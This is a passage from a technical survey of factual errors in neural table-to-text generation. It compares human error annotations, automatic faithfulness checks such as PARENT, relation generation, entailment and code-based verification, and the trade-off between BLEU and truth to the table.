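If omissions counted as errors, the share of faulty sentences from T5-large would rise from 13% to 44%. Some of the individual errors are not factual errors in the usual sense. Of the 103 from T5-large, 22 were missing or damaged letters in non-English names, such as "Sanj" for Sanjō.

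T5-large made fewer errors overall than T5-small but slightly more number errors. Each model made only 7 to 12 number errors, so that last difference could easily be due to chance.

### When "hallucinated" excludes the wrong number

For SciGen, Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, in *SciGen*, evaluated statements instead of words. They took 58 tables from computational linguistics papers, together with the descriptions that BART and T5-large generated after training on three different amounts of data. They split each description into individual statements and gave each statement one of four labels:

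- Entailed: the target description makes the same statement.
- Extra: the target does not make the statement, but the table shows that it is correct.
- Incorrect: the statement is relevant to the table but false.
- Hallucinated: the statement has nothing to do with the table.

These labels give four ratios. Recall is the share of the target's statements that the model's text covers, and precision is the share of the model's statements that are entailed. Correctness is the share of the model's statements that are entailed or extra, and hallucination is the share with the last label.

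Suppose the target for the constructed text above states only that the full model has higher precision and that its F1 is 0.8 points higher. The text covers only the F1 difference, so recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/5. The precision and F1 scores it gives are correct but extra, so correctness is 3/5. The training time is the only hallucinated statement, so the hallucination ratio is 1/5. The misplaced 83.7 is incorrect, and none of the four ratios counts it directly.

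Since every statement gets exactly one label, the share of incorrect statements is whatever remains after subtracting correctness and hallucination from 1:

| Model | Training pairs | Correctness | Hallucination | Incorrect (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 200 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| BART | 13,607 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| BART | 39,969 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| T5-large | 200 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
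| T5-large | 13,607 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| T5-large | 39,969 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

When the training data for T5-large grew from 13,607 to 39,969 pairs, hallucination fell by 8 percentage points, but incorrect statements rose by 12. Someone who looked only at the hallucination ratio would rank the last model in the table best, although about half its statements were false claims about things the table covers.

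The earlier preprint by Moosavi and colleagues rounds these figures to one decimal place. Hallucination falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and correctness from 0.4 to 0.3, so the remaining share, incorrect statements, rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Each rounded ratio could be off by up to 0.05, so the true share of incorrect statements could be between 0.3 and 0.5 before the increase in data and between 0.5 and 0.7 after it. The rounded figures therefore rule out a fall, and the published version confirms a rise from 0.39 to 0.51.

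An earlier increase in training data, from 200 pairs to 13,607, improved all three measures for both models. The pairs added in the last step came from machine learning papers, while the test tables came from computational linguistics, and Moosavi and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the drop in correctness. With only 58 descriptions in each set, the four-point difference in correctness means little, but the 12-point rise in incorrect statements is harder to dismiss.

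These incorrect statements include false comparisons as well as misplaced numbers. One BART description, for example, contained the false claim that one machine translation system did slightly better than another. Because the label covers both kinds of error, it can't be used to count how often a model took a number from the wrong cell.

### Errors weighted by length and severity

In *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?*, Yin and Wan (2022) compared five models on four datasets. Three of the models were pretrained (T5-small, T5-base and BART-base). The other two were a plain Transformer and a Transformer with the pointer-generator's copying mechanism. The datasets were E2E, WikiBio, ToTTo and WebNLG. WebNLG's inputs are short lists of facts from a database based on Wikipedia. Each model generated texts for 80 inputs per dataset, which gave 1,600 texts.

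Annotators sorted errors into eight types, five for accuracy and three for fluency. They also rated each error as minor, major or critical, with a weight α of 1, 3 or 7. If L is the length of an error in words and N is the number of words in all the texts, the score for one type of error, in points out of 100, is

E = 100 × Σ αL / N, summed over all errors of that type

An omission has no words, so it counts as one word long. A model's overall score is 100 minus its scores for all eight error types.

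In the constructed text, the penalty for a one-word major error, such as the misplaced recall score of 83.7, would be 100 × 3 × 1 / 31 = 9.7 points. If an annotator marked the whole four-word sentence about training time as a major error, the penalty would be 38.7 points. The recall score would probably mislead a reader more, but its penalty is only a quarter as large because it is shorter.

An out-of-context number is what Yin and Wan call an intrinsic inaccuracy, in which the output distorts something from the input. In their example, the input gives Round Rock as the largest city in Williamson County, Texas, and Georgetown as the county seat, but the model described Georgetown as the largest city. Extrinsic inaccuracies introduce content that is not in the input, and additions repeat input content that the text does not need.

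The figures below are their results averaged over the four datasets. Lower is better for individual error types, and higher is better for the overall score.

| Model | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Omission | Addition | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.3 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 70.0 |
| Transformer with copying | 6.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 75.8 |
| T5-small | 4.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 87.9 |
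| BART-base | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 90.5 |
| T5-base | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 92.6 |

The pretrained models did better on every error type shown here, but by different amounts. T5-base's score for extrinsic errors (invented content) was 85% lower than the plain Transformer's, and its score for intrinsic errors (distorted input content) was 69% lower. All three pretrained models had higher intrinsic than extrinsic error scores. This agrees with the SciGen results, where T5-large produced more incorrect statements than hallucinated ones.

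Copying reduced intrinsic errors on three of the four datasets, but they rose slightly on WikiBio. The average for additions more than doubled, mostly because of ToTTo, though Yin and Wan describe the increase as slight. They suspect that a decoder tends to keep copying a passage once it has begun.

The researchers' method of selecting texts may make all the models look better than they are. Two people annotated each text, and the researchers replaced it with another if the two scores were too far apart. Annotators could also reject texts that confused them. A sentence as ambiguous as the one about "Dwyane Dragic" might therefore have been left out of the results.

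### Comparing rates across studies

The safest comparisons are between systems whose output the same people annotated, using the same labels on the same kind of data. The basketball counts meet this standard, and the human-written summaries nearly do. Yin and Wan's scores allow comparisons between their five models, but converting them into errors per text would require the original annotations.

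In numericNLG, 68% of the facts in T5's descriptions were contradicted, but that count left out statements the table neither supports nor contradicts. Leaving the hallucinated statements out of SciGen's count makes the two rates more comparable. For T5-large with the most training data, 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.35) gives 59% incorrect. The two studies used different tables and divided texts into facts differently, so the nine-point gap does not show which model was more accurate. But both rates indicate that fine-tuned T5 got more than half of its checkable claims about scientific tables wrong.

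Error rates per 100 words still reflect differences between tasks. T5-large made 10 number errors in 754 ToTTo sentences, or roughly 0.08 per 100 words at about 17 words per sentence. Rebuffel and colleagues' basketball system averaged 4.67 in a summary of about 290 words, or 1.6 per 100 words, about 20 times the T5 rate. The T5 model had only a few highlighted cells to describe, while the basketball system had to choose from hundreds of numbers, so the task alone could account for much of the gap.

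Annotators also have to apply the labels in the same way. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024), three annotators assigned error categories to 60 ToTTo outputs and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.622, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mainly about wrong words, context errors and additions. Wrong numbers seem easier to recognise. When a second annotator checked 320 sentences from the study by Sundararajan and colleagues, both annotators marked the same eight number errors but often disagreed about which statements were impossible to check.

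## Checking text against the table automatically

Checking texts by hand is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system, so researchers have written programs that compare a text with its table. The sentence "our full model reaches 83.7 recall" is a good test for these programs. It is false because 83.7 is the recall of Lee et al., but the name and the number both occur in the mention-detection table. A program that checks only grounding (whether names and values occur in the table) will accept the sentence. To reject it, a program has to work out which row and column the sentence is about.

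### Do the words occur in the table?

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) introduces PARENT, a score for datasets like WikiBio, whose target descriptions often contain facts missing from the table. BLEU compares the generated text only with the target, so it lowers a system's score for leaving those facts out. PARENT also compares the generated text with the table.

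It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n-gram g it estimates w(g), the probability that the table supports g. In the simpler of two versions, w(g) is the share of g's words that occur anywhere in the table, in a header or a cell. The precision for n-grams of length n is then

Eₙ = (1 / Nₙ) Σ [p(g) + (1 − p(g)) w(g)], summed over the Nₙ n-grams in the generated text

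Here p(g) is 1 if the target also contains g and 0 if it does not. (It falls in between if the text repeats g more often than the target does.) An n-gram from the target therefore counts in full, and any other counts for w(g). The overall precision is the geometric mean of the four values.

Suppose the target is "our full model achieves higher precision". "Reaches" is the only word in the false sentence that is missing from the table, so the four precisions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 3/4, and their geometric mean is 0.78. Replacing 83.7 with the correct 82.2 does not change any of these precisions. If the target were the correct sentence, the false one would still get 0.89.

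PARENT also includes recall, which has two parts:

recall = (recall of the target)^(1 − λ) × (recall of the table)^λ

Recall of the target is the share of its n-grams that the text reproduces, with each n-gram weighted by w(g) so that those the table doesn't support count for little. Recall of the table is the share of each table value that appears in the text, averaged over all records. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each kind of recall counts. Mentioning Lee et al.'s 83.7 raises recall of the table as much as mentioning 82.2, so with the first target the true and false sentences also have the same recall. PARENT combines precision and recall into a single score, so both sentences get the same score.

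The second version of w(g) uses counts of how often table words and target-text words occur together. For each word, it takes the best match from anywhere in the table, so it also ignores rows and columns.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, count entities instead of n-grams. A standard language tool finds the names, dates and numbers in the text, and a program tries to match each one to a value in the table. Numbers have to match exactly, while names may match in part. The hallucination ratio is the number of unmatched entities divided by the number of words. Both scores penalise an invented number but not a misplaced one:

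| Sentence | PARENT precision | Unmatched entities per word |
|---|---|---|
| Our full model reaches 82.2 recall (true) | 0.78 | 0 |
| Our full model reaches 83.7 recall (out-of-context number) | 0.78 | 0 |
| Our full model reaches 88.7 recall (invented number) | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Liu and colleagues had three annotators check the program's decisions on 400 pairs of tables and texts about people. Its decisions about hallucinated entities were correct 93.7% of the time. However, the annotators judged only the entities that the program had flagged, so the figure does not cover hallucinations that the program missed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss many hallucinations that do not involve an entity. It also does not catch numbers used in the wrong claim.

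To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 comparisons in which crowd workers chose the better of two WikiBio texts. PARENT's correlation with the workers' preferences between systems averaged 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. For single pairs of texts, though, it agreed with the workers only about 60% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. A WikiBio table also describes only one person, so there is no second row from which a model could take a number.

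For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues changed PARENT so that recall of the table covers only the highlighted cells. Precision still uses the whole table, so a number from an unhighlighted cell counts as supported. A higher PARENT score, such as the one Tian and colleagues reported for confident decoding, is therefore evidence of less unsupported wording but not of fewer misplaced numbers.

### Looking up each record

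Relation generation, a measure from Wiseman and colleagues, extracts records from a text and looks each one up in the table. A program lists every entity-value pair in a sentence, and a classifier predicts which attribute, if any, connects each pair. In the false sentence, the pair is (our full model, 83.7), and the classifier should predict recall. The table has no record (our full model, recall, 83.7), so the claim counts as wrong. Precision is the share of extracted records that the table contains.

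The classifier learns from human-written game summaries, and the box scores supply the labels. Sometimes a pair matches several records. In the game between Orlando and Detroit, Tobias Harris had five rebounds and five steals, so "Harris" and "five" could belong to either. With T(e, m) for the set of attributes that match entity e and value m, training minimises

−Σ log Σ p(t | e, m), with the outer sum over all pairs and the inner sum over every t in T(e, m)

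Training rewards the classifier for giving probability to any matching attribute. If no record matches, the correct label is "unrelated". On new summaries, the classifier was more than 90% accurate and found about 60% of the relations that the records supported.

Wiseman and colleagues compared the measure with human judgment by asking online workers to count the facts in each sentence that the box score supported or contradicted. Dividing the supported facts by the total gives the shares in the last column:

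| Text | Relation generation precision | Facts supported, according to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint copying | 48% | 42% |
| Joint copying with reconstruction | 58% | 56% |
| The same with an extra penalty in training | 61% | 68% |
| Conditional copying | 69% | 67% |
| Human writers | 92% | 74% |

The first four rows are neural systems, and the two measures rank them almost identically. The figure for human writers looks too low. It corresponds to 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence, or about ten in a 14-sentence summary. The annotators in the study by Thomson and colleagues found only 1.58 errors per human-written summary, excluding statements they could not check. The online workers may have marked some facts as contradicted only because the box score did not contain them.

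### High precision with sixteen errors per summary

The systems of Puduppully and colleagues and of Rebuffel and colleagues both have a relation generation precision above 0.87, yet annotators found an average of more than 16 errors per summary from each. Thomson and colleagues call this worrying because readers could take such a high score to mean that the texts are accurate.

The two results are compatible because precision covers only the records that the program extracts, and many errors never become records. In the output of Rebuffel and colleagues' system, fewer than a third of the errors were wrong numbers. Most of the others were wrong names or words. The classifier has no attribute for a wrong day of the week, or for the claim that a team trailing at halftime had a "strong" first half.

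The program also misses errors of the kinds it can detect. Its classifier is trained on texts whose claims mostly match the data, with no examples of hallucination. According to Thomson and colleagues, relation generation can detect only wrong names and numbers, and it finds fewer than 40% of those.

The best system that Wiseman and colleagues tested produced 12.82 correct records per summary at a precision of 71.82%, so the program extracted about 18 records from each summary and rejected about 5. Annotators checking by hand found 24.33 errors per summary in the output of Wiseman and colleagues' system. The early scores are also only approximate. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018), the paper on Puduppully and colleagues' system, reports a bug in the code that calculated them.

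Using the method on scientific tables would require a new extractor, because the original assumes that every table has the same attributes, which is true of box scores but not of tables in general. The extractor that Dhingra and colleagues trained for WikiBio had an F1 of only 35.1%, but relation generation with it still had an average correlation of 0.70 with human preferences between systems. A poor extractor can apparently be good enough to rank systems even if it is of little use for finding a particular wrong number.

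### Does the table entail the text?

In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) avoid extraction by turning the table into sentences. They then use a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

The check runs in both directions:

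1. To find hallucinations, the program joins all the table's facts into a premise and uses the generated text as the hypothesis. If "entails" is not the most probable answer, the text counts as hallucinated.
2. To find omissions, it uses the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as a hypothesis. Any fact that the text does not entail counts as omitted.

Their general template is "The [attribute] of [entity] is [value]". For the mention-detection table, the premise would include "The recall of Lee et al. is 83.7" and "The recall of our full model is 82.2". The false sentence contradicts the second, so the check should catch it. But the inference model has to match each number to the right name, which the model that wrote the sentence failed to do, and it could make the same mistake.

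Dušek and Kasner tested the method on E2E and WebNLG, using templates specific to each attribute. They compared its results with those of a hand-written script on E2E and with crowd workers' ratings on WebNLG. They then examined 100 disagreements from each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement on whether a text has an error | Disagreements in which the method was right | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
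| E2E | 93.3% | 45 of 100 | 96% |
| WebNLG | 77.5% | 42 of 100 | 87% |

The last column adds those disagreements to the agreement rate, assuming the method was right whenever the two agreed. Some crowd workers gave low ratings to accurate texts because the grammar was poor.

Both datasets have short inputs with little that a model could confuse. Accuracy hardly fell as the number of facts grew, but a box score has more than 600 records. Game summaries also deliberately omit most of the data, so only the check for hallucinations would make sense for them.

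An entailment check can also reject reasonable inferences. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, used a simpler detector on Spanish weather reports. It flagged a mention of hail, which was not in the data, but a meteorologist rated the mention as acceptable because occasional hail is possible when the whole region has rainy weather.

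### Marking the wrong words

An entailment check gives one result for a whole text, whereas the system that Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021) built in *Text-in-Context* labels each word of a basketball summary as correct or as one of the error types that Thomson and Reiter defined. It also begins by turning the data into sentences, including some facts that the program has to derive, such as which team won the first half. The simplest form of this step produces about 569 sentences per game.

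The labelling language model can process only 512 tokens at once, about a tenth of these sentences. For each sentence in the summary, the system therefore selects up to 40 facts with the most similar meaning, and the model processes them alongside the sentence. A version for scientific tables would have to retrieve "The recall of our full model is 82.2" to mark 83.7 as wrong. If it retrieved only the fact about Lee et al., the model's input would contain a matching number and measure.

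Only 60 annotated summaries were available for training, so Kasner and colleagues also planted errors in human-written summaries. They replaced numbers with random values close to the originals and swapped players' names. Swapping a name but not the numbers puts those numbers out of context, as when a summary credited Solomon Hill's 30 points to Lou Williams. In development tests, models trained only on planted errors found at most about a third of the real errors, while the best model trained on both kinds of data found 61%.

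Kasner and colleagues entered their system in a competition to reproduce the annotators' error marks on 30 new summaries. Recall here is the share of the errors marked by annotators that the system found, and precision is the share of the system's marks that were correct.

| Error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 78% | 75% |
| Name | 75% | 85% |
| Word | 51% | 48% |
| Context, not checkable or other | 0% | (none marked) |
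| All | 69% | 76% |

This was the best result for a fully automatic system, and it was far better than relation generation at detecting wrong numbers. A hybrid entry, in which a program highlighted possible errors and a person made the decisions, did better, with a recall of 84% and a precision of 88%. The program alone had a recall of 50% and a precision of 33%.

The annotators listed 622 errors, including 84 that no automatic system detected. Thomson and colleagues found that only 27 of the 84 were simple mistakes in names or statistics. Another 26 were in comparisons between the teams, and 14 involved the phrase "only other", as in a claim that someone was the only other player to score at least ten points. To check that phrase, a system needs every player's score and a record of which players the text has already mentioned.

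### Running code on the table

A computer can check comparisons and counts exactly if someone first translates the claim into code. For the false sentence, one line of Python is enough:

`table.loc["Our full model", "Recall"] == 83.7`

The result is False, because that cell contains 82.2. The method depends on translating the sentence into code correctly. A careless programmer might write `(table["Recall"] == 83.7).any()`, which tests whether any model has a recall of 83.7. The result would be True, and the check would miss the mistake in the sentence.

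Mai Mohamed Eida and colleagues had language models write this kind of code in *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (September 2026). Their task, called STAT-TO-TEXT, is to write claims about a table using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". These words have exact conditions. If R is the set of rows that a claim is about and S is the set of rows with the property in question, then

most(R, S) is true if and only if |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

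GPT-5.5 generated 100 tables on subjects such as health care and sport, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open-weight models wrote 20 claims about each table. Each model then wrote a Python script to test its own claims. It was given the column names but not the cells, so it could not fit the code to particular values.

Given a table of 15 patients, GPT-OSS 120B wrote "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL". Only three of the six patients over 60 have cholesterol above 200, so the script correctly rejected the claim. Every term in the claim refers to something in the table, so a check for grounding would have accepted it.

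Eida and colleagues measured grounding and accuracy separately. For each model, people also judged 600 claims from 30 tables. The last two columns below are counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Grounding | Accuracy, by script | Accuracy in sample, by script | Accuracy in sample, by people | Script and people agree | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
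| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% | 90 of 338 | 32 of 262 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% | 46 of 452 | 4 of 148 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% | 22 of 554 | 2 of 46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.5% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 14 of 579 | 1 of 21 |

Llama 3.1 8B had perfect grounding, but its scripts rejected more than half of its claims. Across the four models, higher grounding did not mean higher accuracy, since the two Llama models had the highest grounding and the lowest accuracy.

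The main weakness of the design is that each model wrote both the claims and the scripts that tested them. A model that writes poor claims may also write poor scripts, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Its scripts rejected 27% of the claims that people judged true, compared with 2% for GPT-OSS 120B. The scripts therefore exaggerate the difference between these two models, which in the sample is 48 percentage points when measured by the scripts and 40 when judged by people. Having the strongest model write all the scripts would have separated the quality of the claims from the quality of the checking.

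Some of the faulty scripts checked for the wrong quantifier. Llama 3.1 8B generated the claim that most employees in a table had a performance rating of at least 4.0. Only one employee had a lower rating, but the script treated "most" as "all" and rejected the claim. Another claim was that at least one farm grew corn with less than 645 kg of fertiliser. The script found such a farm, which used 611 kg, but listed it as a violation.

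Across all four models, the scripts' results differed from human judgments on 211 of 2,400 claims, and in 172 of these the script rejected a true claim. Eida and colleagues therefore treat the scripts' figures as lower bounds on accuracy. That is reasonable for these models' averages, but not for individual results from a weak model, since Llama 3.1 8B's scripts accepted about one in eight of its false claims.

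The accuracy figures also exclude between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables for each model, because the model never finished its claims or its script did not run. If those tables were harder than the rest, the figures overstate the models' accuracy.

### Judges and inferred claims

A language model can also read the table and the text and give a verdict without writing any code. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way to find misquoted table values in answers to questions. Three annotators with PhD-level training reviewed 100 of its verdicts and on average considered 92.67% of them correct. In one case, the response quoted every table value accurately but gave a wrong final answer, and the model correctly attributed this to a calculation error.

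The researchers gave the judge the correct answer to each question so that it would miss fewer errors. This help would not be available for most generated descriptions, because a description of a table has no single correct answer.

Claims that do more than repeat a cell are harder to judge. Kristýna Onderková and colleagues studied such claims in *FreshTab* (2025), where people judged what four models had written about tables. Citing this study, Onderková and Dušek conclude in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that automatic measures of faithfulness, including language models as judges, have limited reliability, especially for inferences.

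They are developing a check based on formal logic instead. A program stores each cell as a fact with a row, a header and a value, and a language model translates the claim into a query in the programming language Prolog. For the false sentence, the query could be

`cell(R, model, 'our full model'), cell(R, recall, '83.7')`

Both conditions use the variable R, so they have to hold in the same row. No row satisfies both, so the query fails. It would succeed if one condition used R1 and the other used R2, because the name and the number could then come from different rows.

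Onderková and Dušek tested the method on human-written claims from LogicNLG, a dataset of logical statements about tables. It verified about 80% of them, up from 65% before they added a step that matches different names for the same thing. They also examined 20 claims that had failed verification and seemed to depend on an unstated assumption. In ten cases the language model had written the wrong query, and in six the claim contained a wrong name or value. The other four depended on information missing from the table, such as whether a radio frequency is AM or FM.

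The method can also suggest an assumption that would make a failed claim true. One claim is that the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two different cars, but the table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M. The claim is true only if the two Alfa Romeos count as the same car.

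## Closeness to the target description against truth to the table

Automatic checks can compare a text with its table, but training still rewards a model for predicting the human writer's words, and researchers often choose between models using BLEU, which measures overlap with those words. These practices can favor less accurate texts. In several studies, BLEU rose while the texts became less true to their tables.

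### An argument for a trade-off

The simplest explanation is a short argument:

1. To get the highest possible closeness score, a text has to reproduce the target description.
2. Many target descriptions contain statements that their tables do not support.
3. For those tables, only a text with unsupported statements can get the highest score.

Premise 1 holds almost by definition, although if a table has several targets, reproducing any one of them is enough. Premise 2 depends on the dataset. Dhingra and colleagues describe divergence as hallucination in the target text itself, which is common in WikiBio. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) had people judge texts for 300 WikiBio tables, and only 32.0% of the human-written targets counted as factual. A system that reproduced every target would score 100 BLEU, yet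 about two thirds of its texts would contain something the table does not support. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) found that about 40% of the content of RotoWire's game summaries had no direct source in the box score.

The conclusion covers only perfect scores, and no system comes near one. A model that scores 40 BLEU could in principle become both closer to the targets and more accurate. But BLEU can also favour unsupported guesses well below the maximum. The constructed table for Ann Reed gives her name, birth year and nationality, but no occupation. Suppose that 30% of the targets for such tables end with "American politician", 60% name some other one-word occupation, and 10% stop after "American". Leaving out punctuation, the two obvious outputs score as follows:

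| Output | Target says "politician" (30%) | Target names another occupation (60%) | Target names none (10%) | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Reed (born 1961) is an American | 87 | 87 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Ann Reed (born 1961) is an American politician | 100 | 84 | 84 | 88.9 |

The shorter output is always true to the table, but BLEU's penalty for short texts usually lowers its score by 13 points. Adding "politician" gives a higher average BLEU score, even though the table never supports the word and fewer than a third of the targets contain it.

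### Clean targets

If a target contains only what the table supports, premise 2 fails. A text that reproduces such a target exactly is also true to the table, so the two goals no longer conflict for that text. When texts differ from the target, a false one can still be closer to it than a true one.

ToTTo shows how much true descriptions can differ. Several annotators revised the same Wikipedia sentence to fit the same table, and Parikh and colleagues found that the final versions scored only 69 BLEU against each other. The unrevised sentences scored 43 against the final versions, even though annotators had found unsupported phrases in most of them. The best model scored about the same, 44, with the advantage of being scored against several targets.

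Moosavi and colleagues give an example of a false text that is close to its target. A table in SciGen shows the accuracy of two language-understanding models with and without added "coverage" features, which improve both models. One description correctly reports the improvements, but another states that the features significantly reduce both models' performance, most of all on the Glockner dataset, where the improvement was largest.

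| Similarity score (higher is closer) | True description | False description |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 11.65 | 12.18 |
| METEOR | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MoverScore | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| BLEURT | −0.57 | −0.54 |

The false description scores better on every measure except METEOR. Divergence is an unlikely explanation, because SciGen's expert annotators kept only passages that a writer could produce from the table and its caption. The differences are small and come from a single pair, so they don't show that these scores are generally better for false descriptions, only that the scores can fail to distinguish a finding from its opposite.

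The same problem can affect the ranking of whole systems. After training on SciGen's largest set, BART scored 5.04 BLEU and T5-large 3.84. But in the human evaluation, 22% of BART's statements were correct, compared with 35% of T5-large's.

Even a clean target can favour an out-of-context number. Suppose the target for the mention-detection table is "Lee et al. reach 83.7 recall", which is true. The true output "our full model reaches 82.2 recall" shares one word with it, while the false output "our full model reaches 83.7 recall" shares two words and a two-word sequence. BLEU counts these matches regardless of which model the number belongs to.

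### True texts that count as errors

Low closeness to the target can also make a good system look worse than it is. In *Table-To-Text generation and pre-training with TABT5*, Andrejczuk, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) built a version of T5 with codes for each token's row and column and further pretraining on Wikipedia tables. They read a random sample of 80 of its errors on ToTTo. Of these, 55% were paraphrases of the target, and 72.5% were acceptable when outputs that left out only minor details were included.

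TabT5 wrote one of the paraphrases, "In 2016, Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn in Kids in Love", for the target "Alma Jodorowsky had the role of Evelyn in the 2016 film Kids in Love". If punctuation marks count as words and capitals are ignored, the paraphrase scores 23 BLEU against this target, while a constructed sentence that copies the target but replaces Alma Jodorowsky with Maisie Williams scores 85.

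The 72.5% is a share of 80 outputs that had all been counted as errors, not TabT5's accuracy on ToTTo. The other 27.5% included grammatical errors, hallucinations and wrong answers. About half of the hallucinations were fluent sentences close in meaning to the target but with a wrong name, such as the Washington Wizards instead of the Washington Huskies. Andrejczuk and colleagues suspect that their pretraining encouraged these errors, because it taught the model to fill hidden table cells with plausible names.

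### Hallucinated facts and short texts

Wang points out that hallucinated facts can raise BLEU without lowering relation generation precision, which covers only the records that a program can extract. Many RotoWire summaries end with the teams' next games, which are not in the box score, so a system that makes up a next game will share words with those summaries. In a sample of 30 summaries, 44% of the unsupported content was about past games or career statistics, and 21% was about the schedule.

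Wang removed unsupported content from the training summaries and retrained three systems, but left the test summaries unchanged. The last column below is calculated from the reported matches for one to four words.

| System | Training summaries | Relation generation precision | BLEU | Length penalty | BLEU without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional copying | Original | 74.8% | 14.2 | 1.00 | 14.2 |
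| Conditional copying | Cleaned | 79.9% | 8.7 | 0.61 | 14.4 |
| Content planning | Original | 87.5% | 16.5 | 0.96 | 17.3 |
| Content planning | Cleaned | 91.5% | 10.3 | 0.53 | 19.2 |
| Entity memory | Original | 91.9% | 16.1 | 0.84 | 19.3 |
| Entity memory | Cleaned | 93.1% | 10.2 | 0.57 | 17.8 |

All three systems became more precise, and all three lost more than five points of BLEU. This looks like a steep price for accuracy, but most of it comes from the length penalty. For outputs with a total length of c words and targets with a total of r words, the penalty is

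BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise

A penalty of 0.53 means that the outputs were about 61% as long as the targets. Cleaning had shortened the summaries by almost the same proportion, from about 334 words to 206, so the systems had learned to write shorter texts. Without the penalty, two of the three systems match the original targets slightly or clearly better after cleaning. The entity memory system matches them less well, and Wang found that its outputs had become something like a template.

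Wang then trained and tested systems on an enlarged version of the cleaned data, with extra statistics added to the tables. The four neural systems ranked in the same order on closeness to the target and on precision, from 20.8 BLEU and 82.2% precision to 24.4 BLEU and 95.7% precision. A template system was the most precise at 98.9% but scored only 12.1 BLEU, so even with clean targets, a low BLEU score did not mean that a text was inaccurate.

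The best neural system had an extra training task meant to reduce misplaced numbers. The system had to match each number in the text to the right cell in an empty table, using only the row and column information. Adding this task to the content planning system raised BLEU by about half a point and precision by 1.5 points. In Wang's reading of 30 summaries from each system, the share of sentences with a wrong claim fell from 11.8% to 8.9%.

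### A tag for the amount of hallucination

Some researchers have given up closeness deliberately. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept all the WikiBio training pairs but labelled each one with the amount of unsupported content in its target. The method has three steps:

1. Give every training pair a hallucination score between 0 and 1.
2. Divide the scores into five ranges, each with its own tag, and put the tag in front of the linearised table during training.
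3. When generating new texts, always use the tag for the least hallucination.

The model can then learn from noisy targets without treating them all as examples to imitate. Fillippova tested two ways of calculating the score. One is based on word overlap. If W_x is the set of words in the table and W_y the set of words in the target, the score is

h = 1 − |W_x ∩ W_y| / |W_y|

Three of the eight different words in the target "Ann Reed (born 1961) is an American politician" are missing from the table, so its score is 3/8. Two of the three are "is" and "an", so this method also penalises harmless wording.

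The other method compares two language models with the same design, only one of which receives the table. The score is the share of target words for which the model with the table predicted a different word and the model without the table gave the actual word a higher probability. Suppose a table gives someone's profession as writer but no nationality, and the target says "a French writer". After "a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability. The model without the table gives more probability to nationalities, including "French", so "French" counts towards the score.

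Scoring with language models allows reasonable inferences. One WikiBio target calls Ozren Nedoklan a footballer and manager, although his table has no occupation field. The target's hallucination score is high when based on overlap but zero when based on the language models, because the table lists his clubs and his years as a manager.

People rated 200 outputs from each system, with three ratings per output. Coverage is the number of table cells that a text conveys.

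| System | BLEU | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with the highest BLEU | 45.4 | 41% | 55% | 4.7 |
| Ordinary encoder-decoder | 41.0 | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Confident decoding | 38.1 | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |
| Overlap tag | 36.5 | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Language-model tag | 36.1 | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The rankings by BLEU (closeness to the target description) and by the share of fully faithful texts are almost exactly opposite. The language-model tag lowered BLEU by 4.9 points but raised the share of fully faithful texts by 15 percentage points, without reducing the number of table cells covered.

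Discarding the noisy pairs worked less well. When Filippova trained a model only on the fifth of the data with the lowest overlap scores, BLEU fell to 31.9 and PARENT precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3. Training on all the data with the overlap tag raised PARENT precision to 79.5.

### Control word by word

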